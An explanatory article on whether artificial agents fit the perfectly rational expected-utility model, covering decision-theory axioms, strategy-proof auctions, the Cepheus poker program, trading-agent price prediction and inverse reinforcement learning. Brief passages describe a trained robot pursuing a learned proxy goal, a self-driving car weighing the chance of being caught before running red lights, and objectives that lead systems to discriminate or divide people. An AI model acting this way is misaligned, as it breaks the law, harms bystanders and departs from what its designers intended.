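# When artificial agents can be modelled as perfectly rational, and when they cannot

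## What it means to assume that an agent is perfectly rational

In economics, philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI), a perfectly rational agent is one that always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Roughly, an action's expected utility is the total value of its possible results on the agent's own scale, with each result weighted by its likelihood. The agent may be a person, a firm or a machine. The idea has roots in Aristotle's ethics, and Frank Ramsey gave it mathematical form in the 1920s, as did John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. Economists built their models of markets on it, and AI researchers later adopted it as a description of what they were trying to make. In *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) described the field's aim as a synthetic *homo economicus*, "the mythical perfectly rational agent of neoclassical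 economics".

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines a perfectly rational agent as one that acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility, given the information it has acquired so far. The agent does not need to know everything. A robot that takes a route which is probably clear, and then meets an obstacle, has made no mistake. But acting this way at every instant leaves no time to work out the best action, and real computation takes time. Russell and Subramanian concluded that perfectly rational agents do not exist in any nontrivial environment. The assumption is therefore always an idealisation, like a frictionless surface, and it is useful in some cases and misleading in others.

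### Preferences, utilities and one small choice

The theory starts from preferences. An agent prefers one option to another, or is indifferent between them. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, while many economists take it to be only a disposition to choose. The economists' reading is enough for machines, and Bales (2023) adopts it in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*. On this reading, a robot prefers the left-hand route if it takes that route when both are open.

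A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When each action's result is certain, only the order of the numbers matters. When results depend on chance, the sizes of the differences between the numbers matter too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), one gamble offers even chances of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another offers even chances of 0 and 5. The first gamble looks better because its average utility is 3, compared with 2.5 for the second. But if the numbers represented only an order, we could replace the 5 with 10, which would raise the second gamble's average to 5 and make it look better instead.

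Take a warehouse robot that carries parcels to a loading bay and earns one point for each. At the start of an hour it can use a short aisle or a long one. Four times in five the short aisle is clear and the robot delivers ten parcels; one time in five a pallet blocks the way and it delivers two. The long aisle always yields seven. If utility is simply the number of parcels, the sums are:

- short aisle: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4
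- long aisle: 1 × 7 = 7

The perfectly rational choice is the short aisle.

Now suppose that the warehouse manager needs seven parcels for a lorry that leaves at the end of the hour. For her, seven is nearly as good as ten, and two is a failure. Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, proposed a way to measure such preferences. Their method sets the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, then finds the gamble between them that she would accept as an even swap for the middle one. If she would give up a certain seven parcels only for a 90 per cent chance of ten (with two as the alternative), then seven parcels have a utility of 0.9. A plain parcel count would have put them at 0.625 on the same scale. The short aisle now scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 and the long aisle scores 0.9, so the long aisle becomes the rational choice even though the aisles themselves haven't changed.

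In general, the expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, P(*s*) is the agent's probability for each state, and U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of what the action brings about in that state.

### The four axioms and what they prove

Nothing so far explains why an agent should weight utilities by probabilities and add them up, when it could, say, look only at the worst case. Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered by working backwards. They asked what an agent's preferences would have to be like for the weighted sum to describe them. The objects of preference in their theory are lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability for each, and the conditions, or axioms, are four:

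- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. It never finds them impossible to compare.
- *Transitivity.* If the agent ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, it ranks C at least as high as A.
- *Continuity.* If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs every gain.
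- *Independence.* If the agent prefers B to A, it still does when both come mixed with the same chance of some third outcome C.

Philosophers have disputed all of these axioms. Many reject completeness because they think a rational person need not be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. But if a preference is just a disposition to choose, completeness follows automatically, since the agent will end up choosing something. Continuity looks wrong to anyone who would refuse to risk death for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same person would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. The best-known practical defence of transitivity is that an agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that returns it to where it started.

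Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The function is unique once someone has chosen a zero and a unit, just as a temperature has a unique value once someone has chosen Celsius or Fahrenheit. This result is called a representation theorem because it shows when numbers can represent a pattern of choices. It doesn't establish that any actual agent has such a pattern, which is an empirical question. It also doesn't restrict what the agent values, so a robot that consistently ranked crushed parcels above whole ones could satisfy the axioms.

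In a lottery the probabilities are given, but in most real choices they are not. The manager, for example, may not know how often pallets block the short aisle. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theorem to such cases, using a longer list of axioms that imply both a utility function and a unique set of probabilities. Choices can reveal probabilities because someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails evidently thinks heads more likely. But it takes many choices to infer both utilities and probabilities, since a single choice is compatible with many combinations of the two. If the robot takes the long aisle, it may have the manager's utilities, or its utility may be the number of parcels delivered and it may put the chance of a pallet above 37.5 per cent. Savage separated utilities from probabilities by assuming that the agent can rank every conceivable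 assignment of outcomes to states, including absurd ones such as an act that guarantees a miserable wet stroll even when there is no rain, but no observer of a real machine has such a complete ranking.

### Computing utilities, or only behaving as if

The claim that an agent maximises expected utility can be read literally or in a weaker sense. In *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, Moscati (2023) breaks the literal reading into five steps, which he names after the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. The agent determines the utility of each outcome of an option, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the products, repeats this for every other option, and picks the option with the largest sum.

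Economists have rarely believed that people actually calculate expected utility. Milton Friedman and Savage wrote in 1948, in a passage quoted by Moscati, that individuals "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility". An as-if model predicts choices without specifying the mechanism behind them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem fits this reading closely. Moscati observes that in their version the agent simply takes the lottery it most prefers, and the utility function plays no part in the decision. On this account, the long aisle has the higher expected utility because the robot prefers it, so it would be backwards to explain the robot's choice by that higher utility.

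A machine can be perfectly rational in the literal sense, by calculating the utility of every available policy and choosing the best. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, write this procedure as a few lines of code. It works when there are few policies to check. Real tasks produce so many that a machine can check only a negligible fraction of them, so it will usually, at most, behave approximately as if it were perfectly rational.

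Bales holds that, for predicting AI systems, it does not matter whether an agent really maximises expected utility or only behaves as if it does. He therefore examines only the weaker, as-if claim, and concludes that the main argument for it fails. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that for descriptive purposes it is better to treat utilities and degrees of belief as psychologically real. Bales is right about an as-if model that holds in every situation the agent could meet, because that model already predicts everything the agent would do. But nobody has such a model; observers fit one to the behaviour they have seen and then extend it to new situations. Suppose two robots have chosen the same aisles all year, one by consulting a map and calculating, the other by repeating habits learned in training. The same utility function describes both until somebody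 moves the shelves, and then knowing how each robot chooses helps a good deal in predicting what it will do.

### Three objectives for one robot

Ortega and colleagues stress that "optimal" has meaning only relative to an objective, and one can devise an objective that any given behaviour optimises. So the statement that a robot is perfectly rational is incomplete until someone specifies the objective it is supposed to maximise. An artificial agent has at least three candidate objectives.

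The intended objective is what the designer wants the agent to achieve. In the warehouse, it is something like getting the right parcels onto the lorry, undamaged and on time, without running anyone over. The specified objective is what the designer writes down, which here is one point per parcel. These objectives already led to different choices of aisle. Under the point system, a perfectly rational robot would take the short aisle, while the manager would choose the long one. The robot's reasoning is sound, because the short aisle is the better choice for maximising its score.

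The learned objective is the goal, if there is one, that best describes how the agent behaves after training. Suppose that throughout training a strip of blue tape marked whichever aisle was faster. A robot that learned to follow blue tape would have earned the same points as one that learned to deliver parcels. If a cleaner later moves the tape, the tape-following robot follows it to the new place. The robot then looks irrational when judged by the points it earns, although it may be close to perfectly rational if its goal is to follow tape.

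### What the assumption is for

People assume perfect rationality for different purposes, and evidence that supports one purpose can be irrelevant to another.

The most familiar purpose of assuming perfect rationality is prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes expected utility theory as an account of how people should decide from its frequent use in classical economics as an account of how they do decide. Anyone who uses the theory to forecast a machine's behaviour needs evidence that the forecasts are accurate in conditions like those where the machine will work. The relevant objective is the one the machine has learned, because its behaviour will follow that objective.

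Engineers mostly use the assumption as a target. Ortega and colleagues report that researchers in AI and control theory design agents by encoding the desired behaviour in an objective function, which the agent must then maximise in expectation. They call expected utility the de facto theory of rationality in the field, and they also note that exact solutions are often out of reach. Efficient methods find the best policy when the agent can see the full state of its task and knows how its actions change that state, but no efficient method is known for finding the exact optimum when part of the state is hidden. The target can still be useful if no robot reaches it, but the engineer has to justify the claim that moving closer to it makes things better. This depends on how well the specified objective matches the intended one, because a robot that gets closer to the maximum of a bad objective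 can become worse.

A planner facing an adversary has another reason to assume perfect rationality. Suppose a saboteur can push a pallet into the short aisle after the robot has committed itself. The robot can then no longer rely on the short aisle's average of 8.4 parcels. It should instead follow the cautious rule that Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* calls max-min, which assumes that every action will have its worst result and picks the action whose worst result is least bad. The short aisle guarantees two parcels and the long aisle seven, so the robot should take the long aisle. This choice makes sense even without evidence that the saboteur is clever, because underestimating him could lose five parcels, whereas guarding against a saboteur who does not exist loses 1.4 on average. The rule does depend on what the other agent wants. Ortega and colleagues also work through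 the case of a friendly agent that shares one's utility function. A perfectly rational helper would clear the short aisle, so the robot should go that way and would deliver ten parcels.

### Why the model sat badly on people

In 1955, Simon challenged the assumption as a prediction of how people behave. He wrote that the "economic man" of textbook theory must have broad and clear knowledge of his circumstances, a stable and well-organised set of preferences, and enough skill in computation to find the best option. He saw no evidence that people perform the required calculations in choices of any complexity, and he used chess to show why they could hardly do so. He estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, could be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. By searching only for clearly won positions, he could examine fewer than a hundred of them.

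Limited computing power is not the only difficulty, because people depart from the axioms even when the calculations are easy. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the classic case in the early 1950s, and the *Decision Theory* article gives a version with small prizes. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference implies that 0.34 × U($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × U($2,500), and the second implies the reverse. No utility function over the money can represent both preferences, because together they violate the independence axiom.

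Defenders of the theory reply that winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 brings regret, and that a proper description of the outcomes would include it. This makes the choices consistent with the theory, but it also makes the theory harder to refute. People do break the axioms in experiments, but less consistently than the fame of the example suggests, and how often they do so depends a good deal on the question. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) pooled 81 experiments from 29 studies and judged the effect fragile. It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical and when the middle prize is close to the top one. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2025) examined 14,909 observations of a related anomaly, in which scaling down the chances of two prizes by the same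 factor reverses people's choice between them. It also found that the result depended systematically on how the experimenters had set up the choice.

Machines have different limits and origins, so none of this settles whether the model fits them. Writers on artificial agents have taken four positions. The first is that designed agents fit the model well, because engineers decide what a machine pursues and can supply the computing power to pursue it. The second, which Bales traces to the AI theorists Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that sufficiently capable agents will be driven towards maximising expected utility whatever their design, because an agent that violates the axioms is open to a money pump, a series of acceptable trades that ends in a sure loss. Third, Russell and Subramanian would replace perfect rationality with bounded optimality, a standard that judges an agent by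 whether it runs the best program possible for its machine and environment. The fourth position is that a trained agent may competently pursue a goal other than the one its designers specified.

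## The case that machines fit the rational model better than people

The economists' rational agent may describe machines better than it ever described people, because engineers design machines and can try to make them obey the independence axiom, which people violate when they make Allais's choices. Parkes and Wellman gave the best-known version of this argument in 2015. They called such machines *machina economicus* and suggested that economic theories of market design may prove more relevant to AIs than to people, because AIs will come closer to the theories' assumptions about rationality.

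The claim is that machines come closer to perfect rationality than their owners do, though they may still fall well short of it. The difference mattered in practice to Parkes and Wellman because they expected AIs to form an economy of their own. Someone would then have to write the rules for trade between AIs, and economists already knew a good deal about writing rules for rational traders.

### What a designer can build in

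Wellman had been making a version of the argument for twenty years. In 1995, in *The Economic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, he pointed out that AI researchers already described their machines as rational. The computer scientist Allen Newell had proposed in 1982 that one can predict a machine's behaviour from its knowledge, goals and available actions, on the principle that it will select an action it knows will lead to a goal. Someone who knows that a chess program is trying to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen, without reading its code. Wellman thought Newell's principle was too crude because it does not properly account for partly achieved goals or choices between competing activities. He wanted to replace it with the economists' principle.

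The rational model can also be applied to people, but it often describes them badly. Machines fit it better because their designers can state a goal, judge the machine by it and correct what they find. An economist who finds circular preferences in a shopper can only record them. If a designer finds that a robot prefers the short aisle to the long one, the long one to the ramp, and the ramp to the short aisle, she can treat this as a bug and remove it.

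*Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2019) gives an example of consistency that a designer could impose from the start. Suppose a machine must weigh three kinds of benefit, A, B and C, and its designer asks people how they would trade them off. Someone might say that one unit of A is worth two of B, and one unit of B is worth three of C. To be consistent, they must also say that one unit of A is worth six of C, but people who answer the three questions separately may well say four or ten. Conitzer proposes combining many people's answers into a single objective with ratios that do multiply correctly, which would make the machine more consistent than any of the people it learned from.

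A designer can also choose the agent's strategy. In game theory, a strategy is a set of rules that a player adopts before the game and that determine everything the player does in it. Few people have ever had a strategy in this sense. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, observed in 1996 that a pre-programmed computer always has one, so the game theorist's idealised player, "an imperfect model of human behavior", is quite appropriate for computers. If a mathematician proves that a strategy is optimal, a programmer can therefore install it, and the machine will follow it without having to discover it or understand the proof.

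Wellman had already built agents of this kind. His *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (1993) describes WALRAS, a system in which software agents bid for goods until supply matches demand. Each agent calculates the best quantity of a good to buy or sell at every possible price, assuming that all other prices stay fixed. Wellman programmed the agents to behave as textbooks assume human traders do.

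According to Conitzer, a designer decides not only an agent's goals and strategies but also what it remembers, and even where one agent ends and the next begins. Making a person forget something is usually impossible or wrong, whereas a car's software can delete a passenger's location at the end of each trip. Designers can also commit an agent in advance to a course of action, and Conitzer notes that real security systems already compute the best randomised strategy to commit to.

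The simple version of this argument runs into trouble when machines run the same program. Conitzer imagines two self-driving cars of the same make meeting on the road, each able to drive aggressively or defensively. Each car does better by driving aggressively, whatever the other does, but both do better if both drive defensively than if both drive aggressively. Under standard theory, each car should drive aggressively. But a manufacturer who knows that both cars run the same program would do better to make them defensive. The rational model then describes the manufacturer rather well and the individual car badly, so anyone who applies it has to decide first which of the two is the agent.

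### An auction in which honesty is the best strategy

In *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents* (1995), the economist Varian concedes that critics were right to attack game theory for its "hyper-rational" view of human behaviour. He then suggests, in an often-quoted remark, that hyper-rationality might be an appropriate model for software, since "presumably software agents have much better computational powers than human beings". He offers no evidence for this presumption. The rest of the paper makes a better case, because it deals with situations in which the best strategy takes almost no computing.

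Varian's subject is mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules under which self-interested participants produce a desired result. Suppose a seller wants an item to go to whoever values it most. An ordinary sealed-bid auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays what he bid, can fail to achieve this. Varian describes a bidder who values the item at 2 and wrongly believes that his only rival values it at ½. He bids slightly over ½, so the rival, who actually values it at 1, can outbid him. Bidding well under these rules requires guessing what other people think, and even a fast computer can guess wrong.

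In a Vickrey, or second-price, auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a haulier is auctioning the last space on tonight's lorry, and a software agent is bidding for an owner who values the space at $100. The table shows the owner's gain from three possible bids, depending on the highest competing bid.

| Highest rival bid | Agent bids $80 | Agent bids $100 | Agent bids $120 |
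|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| $90 | 0 | $10 | $10 |
| $110 | 0 | 0 | −$10 |

Bidding below $100 never lowers the price of the space, because the price depends on the rival's bid. It can only lose the auction when winning would have been worthwhile, as in the middle row. Bidding above $100 changes the result only when the rival has also bid more than $100, and then the owner overpays. So the honest bid of $100 is at least as good as any other, whatever the rivals do. Economists call such a strategy dominant, and they call a mechanism strategy-proof if honest reporting is a dominant strategy for every participant.

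The agent in this example doesn't need to predict what its rivals will do or understand how they think. One line of code that bids the owner's value does as well as a perfectly rational bidder with unlimited computing power. The same idea works for more complicated sales. In Varian's generalised version, participants report what every possible bundle is worth to them, the organiser picks the allocation with the greatest total value, and each participant pays the loss that its presence causes the others. In his example, two buyers compete for three identical units. The first values successive units at 10, 8 and 5, and the second at 9, 7 and 6. The best allocation gives two units to the first buyer and one to the second. Without the first buyer, the second would have received all three units, worth 22 to her, instead of one worth 9. The first buyer therefore pays 13 for the two units.

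Varian also explains why strategy-proof rules are less of a special case than they look. Under any other set of rules in which each participant has a dominant strategy, that strategy depends only on the participant's own preferences. An organiser could therefore ask for the preferences and carry out the strategy on everyone's behalf, which leaves nobody with a reason to lie. This result is called the revelation principle. In their book *Rules of Encounter* (1994), Rosenschein and Zlotkin applied the same way of thinking to negotiation between machines that belong to different companies. They thought the designers of such a system might want it to be stable, among other qualities, meaning that no company could gain by building a more manipulative agent. Zlotkin and Rosenschein wrote that once the designers have published the optimal behaviour, "there is nothing better to do than just carry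 it out". However, when they compared two negotiation mechanisms for agents that keep the worth of their goals private, the stricter one was more stable but less efficient than the more tolerant one.

An agent with a simple strategy can do very badly if the rules it operates under don't suit that strategy. Varian describes a selling agent that accepts any offer above its owner's lowest acceptable price. A buyer can start at zero and raise the offer a little at a time until the agent accepts, and so get the item for barely more than the minimum. He compares this to the sale of an Australian satellite-television licence in 1993. A company called Ucom won with a bid of A$212 million and defaulted. It had also made the next-highest bid, defaulted on that too, and after several more rounds paid A$117 million. Honest, simple behaviour is rational only when the agent and the rules fit together,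 so a designer who controls only the agent may not be able to count on it.

### People who misreport when it cannot help them

Strategy-proof rules favour machines only because some people still behave irrationally under them. The evidence for this comes largely from matching markets, which assign students to courses or doctors to hospitals. Many use a procedure called deferred acceptance. Every applicant first applies to their top choice. Each programme provisionally keeps the best applicants it has seen and rejects the others, who apply to their next choices. A programme may drop someone it was keeping if a better applicant turns up. Because no place is final until the process ends, an applicant rejected by their first choice has the same chance at their second as if they had ranked it first. Applicants therefore have no reason to submit anything except their true ranking.

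Israel uses this procedure for graduate courses in psychology. Some programmes offered places both with and without funding, and applicants could rank the two separately. In *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer examined 704 lists that included an unfunded place on a programme with funded ones. In 137 of them, over 19 per cent, the applicant had misreported their preferences. According to the published version, *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, applicants often reported that they would prefer to avoid funding. Presumably many hoped that asking for less would improve their chances. These applicants were highly educated and had a great deal at stake, and the organisers had told them in many ways that reporting truthfully was in their best interest.

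A survey of American medical students supports the same conclusion, but more weakly, because it covers one school and measures intentions. *Misunderstanding the Match* (Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues, 2020) reports that 88 of 140 students expected their "perceived competitiveness" to have at least a moderate influence on how they ranked hospitals, although it should have none under the matching procedure.

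A program in the applicants' position would submit the list it had, and this is probably the clearest case in which a machine fits the model and a person does not. The comparison slightly overstates the machine's advantage, however, because somebody has to supply the list. Even in a strategy-proof market, where the program has no reason to misreport to the organiser, its owner may give it a false list. An applicant who believes that requests for money count against him, for example, may tell his software to ask for an unfunded place, and the software will do so.

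### A nearly perfect poker player

Unlike the earlier examples, poker has no simple optimal strategy, so it tests whether a machine can come close to perfect rationality without one. In *The unintended consequences of rationality*, a 2015 interview from Harvard Paulson School, Parkes cited heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, as a game for which researchers had built a perfectly rational AI.

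Researchers at the University of Alberta developed a poker program called Cepheus. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives the size of the problem as 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points. The researchers were looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can expect at least a fixed average result against any opponent.

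The program approached an equilibrium by playing against itself. At each decision point it recorded its regret for each available action, roughly how much better it would have done by taking that action, and it then chose actions with positive regret more often. It made 1,579 passes through the entire game over 68.5 days, using 900 years of processor time. By the end, the best possible opponent could expect to win 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the game's unit of stakes) per game from it. Bowling and colleagues illustrate how small this is by imagining a person who uses that perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years, and who would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of ending up behind.

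This is unusually good evidence because it measures the distance from the optimum and not just the number of wins. An earlier Alberta program, from 2009, lost only 18.9 thousandths of a big blind per game to Cepheus, but an opponent playing perfectly against it would have won 440.8 thousandths per game. With only match results, researchers would have thought the older program far more rational than it was.

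The same two numbers are also a reason not to call Cepheus perfectly rational without qualification. A player who knew how the 2009 program played and maximised expected winnings against it would have won 440.8 per game, more than twenty times what Cepheus won. Cepheus follows a strategy that is safe against any opponent, and it doesn't adapt to exploit a weak one. The warehouse robot needs this kind of rationality against a saboteur. The methods behind Cepheus are general, and Bowling and colleagues mention uses in security and possible ones in medicine, but the guarantee requires two players with exactly opposed interests. With three players, or with two who could both gain from a deal, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects its user in this way. Poker also has the advantage that its rules make the players' preferences clear, as Conitzer says of such games generally.

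### Hotel prices from an economic model

Poker shows that a machine can come close to the ideal with a great deal of computation. The Trading Agent Competition, an annual tournament in a simulated travel market, provides evidence on whether the ideal helps to predict what imperfect machines will do. Eight programs compete in each game, and each assembles trips for eight clients. A trip is worth 1,000 points, minus 100 for each day it departs from the client's preferred dates, plus extra points for a better hotel and for entertainment. A program's score is the total value of its clients' trips minus what it spent.

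Flights tend to become more expensive during the game, so buying them early usually saves money. But the best travel dates depend on hotel prices, which nobody knows until the hotel auctions close. Nearly every team therefore had its program predict them. *Price Prediction in a Trading Agent Competition* (Wellman, Reeves and colleagues, 2011) surveyed the entrants to the 2002 tournament and compared their predictions over 60 games. Most of the programs used average prices from past games, and two used machine learning. Walverine, the entry from Wellman's own team, used no past prices and calculated its predictions from economic theory.

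Walverine's method assumes that every program buys the best trip for each client at the going prices and ignores its own effect on those prices. It starts with a guessed price for each hotel on each night and calculates how many rooms all 64 clients would want, using the actual preferences of Walverine's own eight clients and the published odds for the other 56. Each hotel has 16 rooms a night. The method raises the price where demand is above 16, lowers it where demand is below, and repeats the calculation for up to 300 rounds.

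Walverine predicted prices as well as the best learning program, a version of ATTac trained on the previous year's games. The small differences between the two were not statistically significant, and Walverine did significantly better than all the other programs. Wellman and colleagues found the model's accuracy striking "given the manifest unreality of its assumptions". None of the other programs predicted prices by looking for an equilibrium, so the model's accuracy can't be explained by competitors all using it.

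The equilibrium model seems to have worked largely because it took flight prices into account. When flights on a certain day are cheap, more clients travel that day and the hotels fill up, however the programs work internally, as long as they make a reasonable effort to serve their clients. Only Walverine and the two learning programs used flight prices. When Wellman and colleagues made Walverine ignore them, its average error, measured by how much value a client lost through a trip chosen on wrong prices, rose from 38.0 to 47.9.

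That makes the result evidence about markets more than about individual machines. The model could not have been used to predict what any single competitor would bid. Walverine, which used the model, finished fifth of the eight finalists, and the winner, WhiteBear, had predicted prices from historical averages. It is also unclear how far the finding extends beyond the tournament, where the organisers had published the scoring rule, the number of rooms and the odds of every client preference. Real advertising auctions are a harder test, because software there bids for people who have not published their preferences. *RoxyBot-06* (2014) describes a later entrant in the same game that also estimated equilibrium prices, in an approach inspired by Walverine's, but found them by simulating a set of rising auctions.

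### What the argument's supporters concede

None of these writers claims that machines are, or will become, perfectly rational in general. Parkes told the Harvard Paulson School that perfect rationality was unattainable for many complicated problems outside the laboratory, and that this would almost certainly not change. The poker result had taken decades of research and applied only to a restricted, two-player form of the game. He thought that *machina economicus* might need its own economic theories to describe how a machine departs from the optimum when a problem is too hard to solve exactly. Zlotkin and Rosenschein left the difficulty of computing good deals between agents for later work. Parkes and Wellman make their proposals about market design conditional on AI coming "close enough that it is useful to think about AIs in rationalistic terms". Whether it does is an empirical question,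 and the answer may well differ between kinds of machine.

They also concede that a rational machine can cause problems. Parkes gives the example of a self-driving car told to reach the city as fast as possible, which might weigh the chance of getting caught and run some red lights. Conitzer warns that objectives that seem natural can mislead designers when a system is used outside games. A classifier that maximizes accuracy may discriminate against a minority, and a social network that shows people whatever earns the most approval may divide them.

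One remedy is to have the machine learn its owner's preferences so that nobody has to write them down. Parkes suggests that an AI looking for a house could show its owner two at a time, ask which is better and build a model from the answers. It could also infer what someone wants by watching what they do every day. The difficulty, he adds, is that this assumes people make rational choices for themselves.

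## Why a known objective makes the assumption testable

Parkes's house-hunting AI would have to infer what its owner wants from what its owner does. Nobody has to do this for the warehouse robot, because its designer set its objective as one point per parcel. She can therefore test the claim that the robot is perfectly rational by checking its behaviour against that objective. No economist can test a shopper this way, because any behaviour is consistent with perfect rationality if the observer doesn't know what the agent wants.

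### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) describes a creature that just twitches on the ground. If the creature gets a utility of 1 for doing whatever it actually does in each situation and 0 for anything else, it maximises its utility perfectly. A situation here means the entire history of the world so far. Grace credits the argument to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who used it to deny that rationality alone would make advanced AI pursue goals in any recognisable sense.

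The same reasoning applies to behaviour that looks like a mistake. In another of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings, so its owner now pays $6 for evenings only. The program seems to have wasted a dollar a week, but it may prefer agreeing to offers, in which case it has done very well. Grace doesn't think this makes the theory of rationality empty, because a program with conflicting internal preferences may still have reason to change them. But an observer who sees only the purchases cannot refute the claim that the program maximises something.

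The assumption of perfect rationality therefore predicts nothing until somebody restricts the utility function. Allais's choices, for example, contradict expected utility theory only if utility depends on money alone. In the robot's case the restriction is as tight as possible, because the specified objective is a single function. If the short aisle yields 8.4 parcels on average and the robot always takes the long one for seven, it loses 1.4 parcels an hour. Someone could still say that it likes long aisles, but this would concede that it doesn't maximise the objective its designer gave it. (It may have learned a different objective in training, which is a separate problem.)

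### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Where nobody has written down an objective, researchers can try to infer one. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give chess as a task with an obvious reward: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The right reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg is much less clear. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, looks for a reward that would explain a set of demonstrations. The program proposes a reward function, calculates the best behaviour under it, compares that behaviour with the demonstrator's, and adjusts the reward to bring the two closer.

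Economists had independently developed a very similar method to infer people's preferences from their choices over time. It can work at a large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Even a perfectly rational demonstrator leaves some of the reward undetermined. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. Nor does giving the robot five points whenever it enters the charging station and taking five away whenever it leaves, with a small correction for the delay between the two, because the gains and losses cancel out. This kind of adjustment is called shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states a theorem that behaviour in one environment can identify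 a reward only up to shaping, however much data the observer collects. A change of scale doesn't matter, because it leaves the agent's preferences the same, and an observer can resolve the remaining ambiguity by watching a rational agent in enough different environments.

### Three readings of one policy

More observation stops helping once the demonstrator may be irrational. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong asked what an observer could learn about such a demonstrator from their complete policy, meaning what they would do in every situation. They modelled the demonstrator as a reward function, which represents what the demonstrator wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all of the demonstrator's skill and biases. The observer sees only the policy that the two produce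 together.

Suppose the warehouse manager always sends the robot down the long aisle when a lorry is due to leave. Let R be a reward for getting seven parcels onto the lorry. At least three explanations fit her behaviour.

| Reading | What she wants | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She maximises R | The lorry to leave with its parcels | She picks the best option | Keeping the long aisle clear |
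| She minimises −R | The lorry to leave without them | She picks the worst option by her own standards | Blocking the long aisle |
| She is indifferent | Nothing in particular | She picks the long aisle whatever the reward | Nothing |

The readings lead to the same predictions about everything she will do, so watching her for another year would not help to choose between them. But they have completely different implications for how to help her. Mindermann and Armstrong proved that this problem arises for any policy and any reward function, because some planner produces that policy when given that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy.

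Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists routinely do, doesn't solve the problem. Most people would call the first reading simpler, because the idea that the manager wants the opposite of everything she works for looks contrived. But Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the policy's own. A program that already contains the policy needs only a few more lines to become a bad explanation. It can add "ignore the reward and do this", or it can award one point for each action in the policy and zero for every other action, then choose whatever earns the most points. These absurd explanations are therefore among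 the simplest available. Reversing the sign of the reward in a sensible explanation and having the planner minimise instead of maximise also adds almost nothing to its length.

The proof requires a programming language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. Someone could invent a language that writes the true explanation as a single digit, but this would only build the answer into the language. Mindermann and Armstrong go further and conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones. They support this with the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects how much they will pay for goods. A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has to separate this bias from their real tastes, and include how strong it is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for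 wine. The absurd explanations need none of this, since they treat everything the person does as either exactly what they wanted or done regardless of what they wanted.

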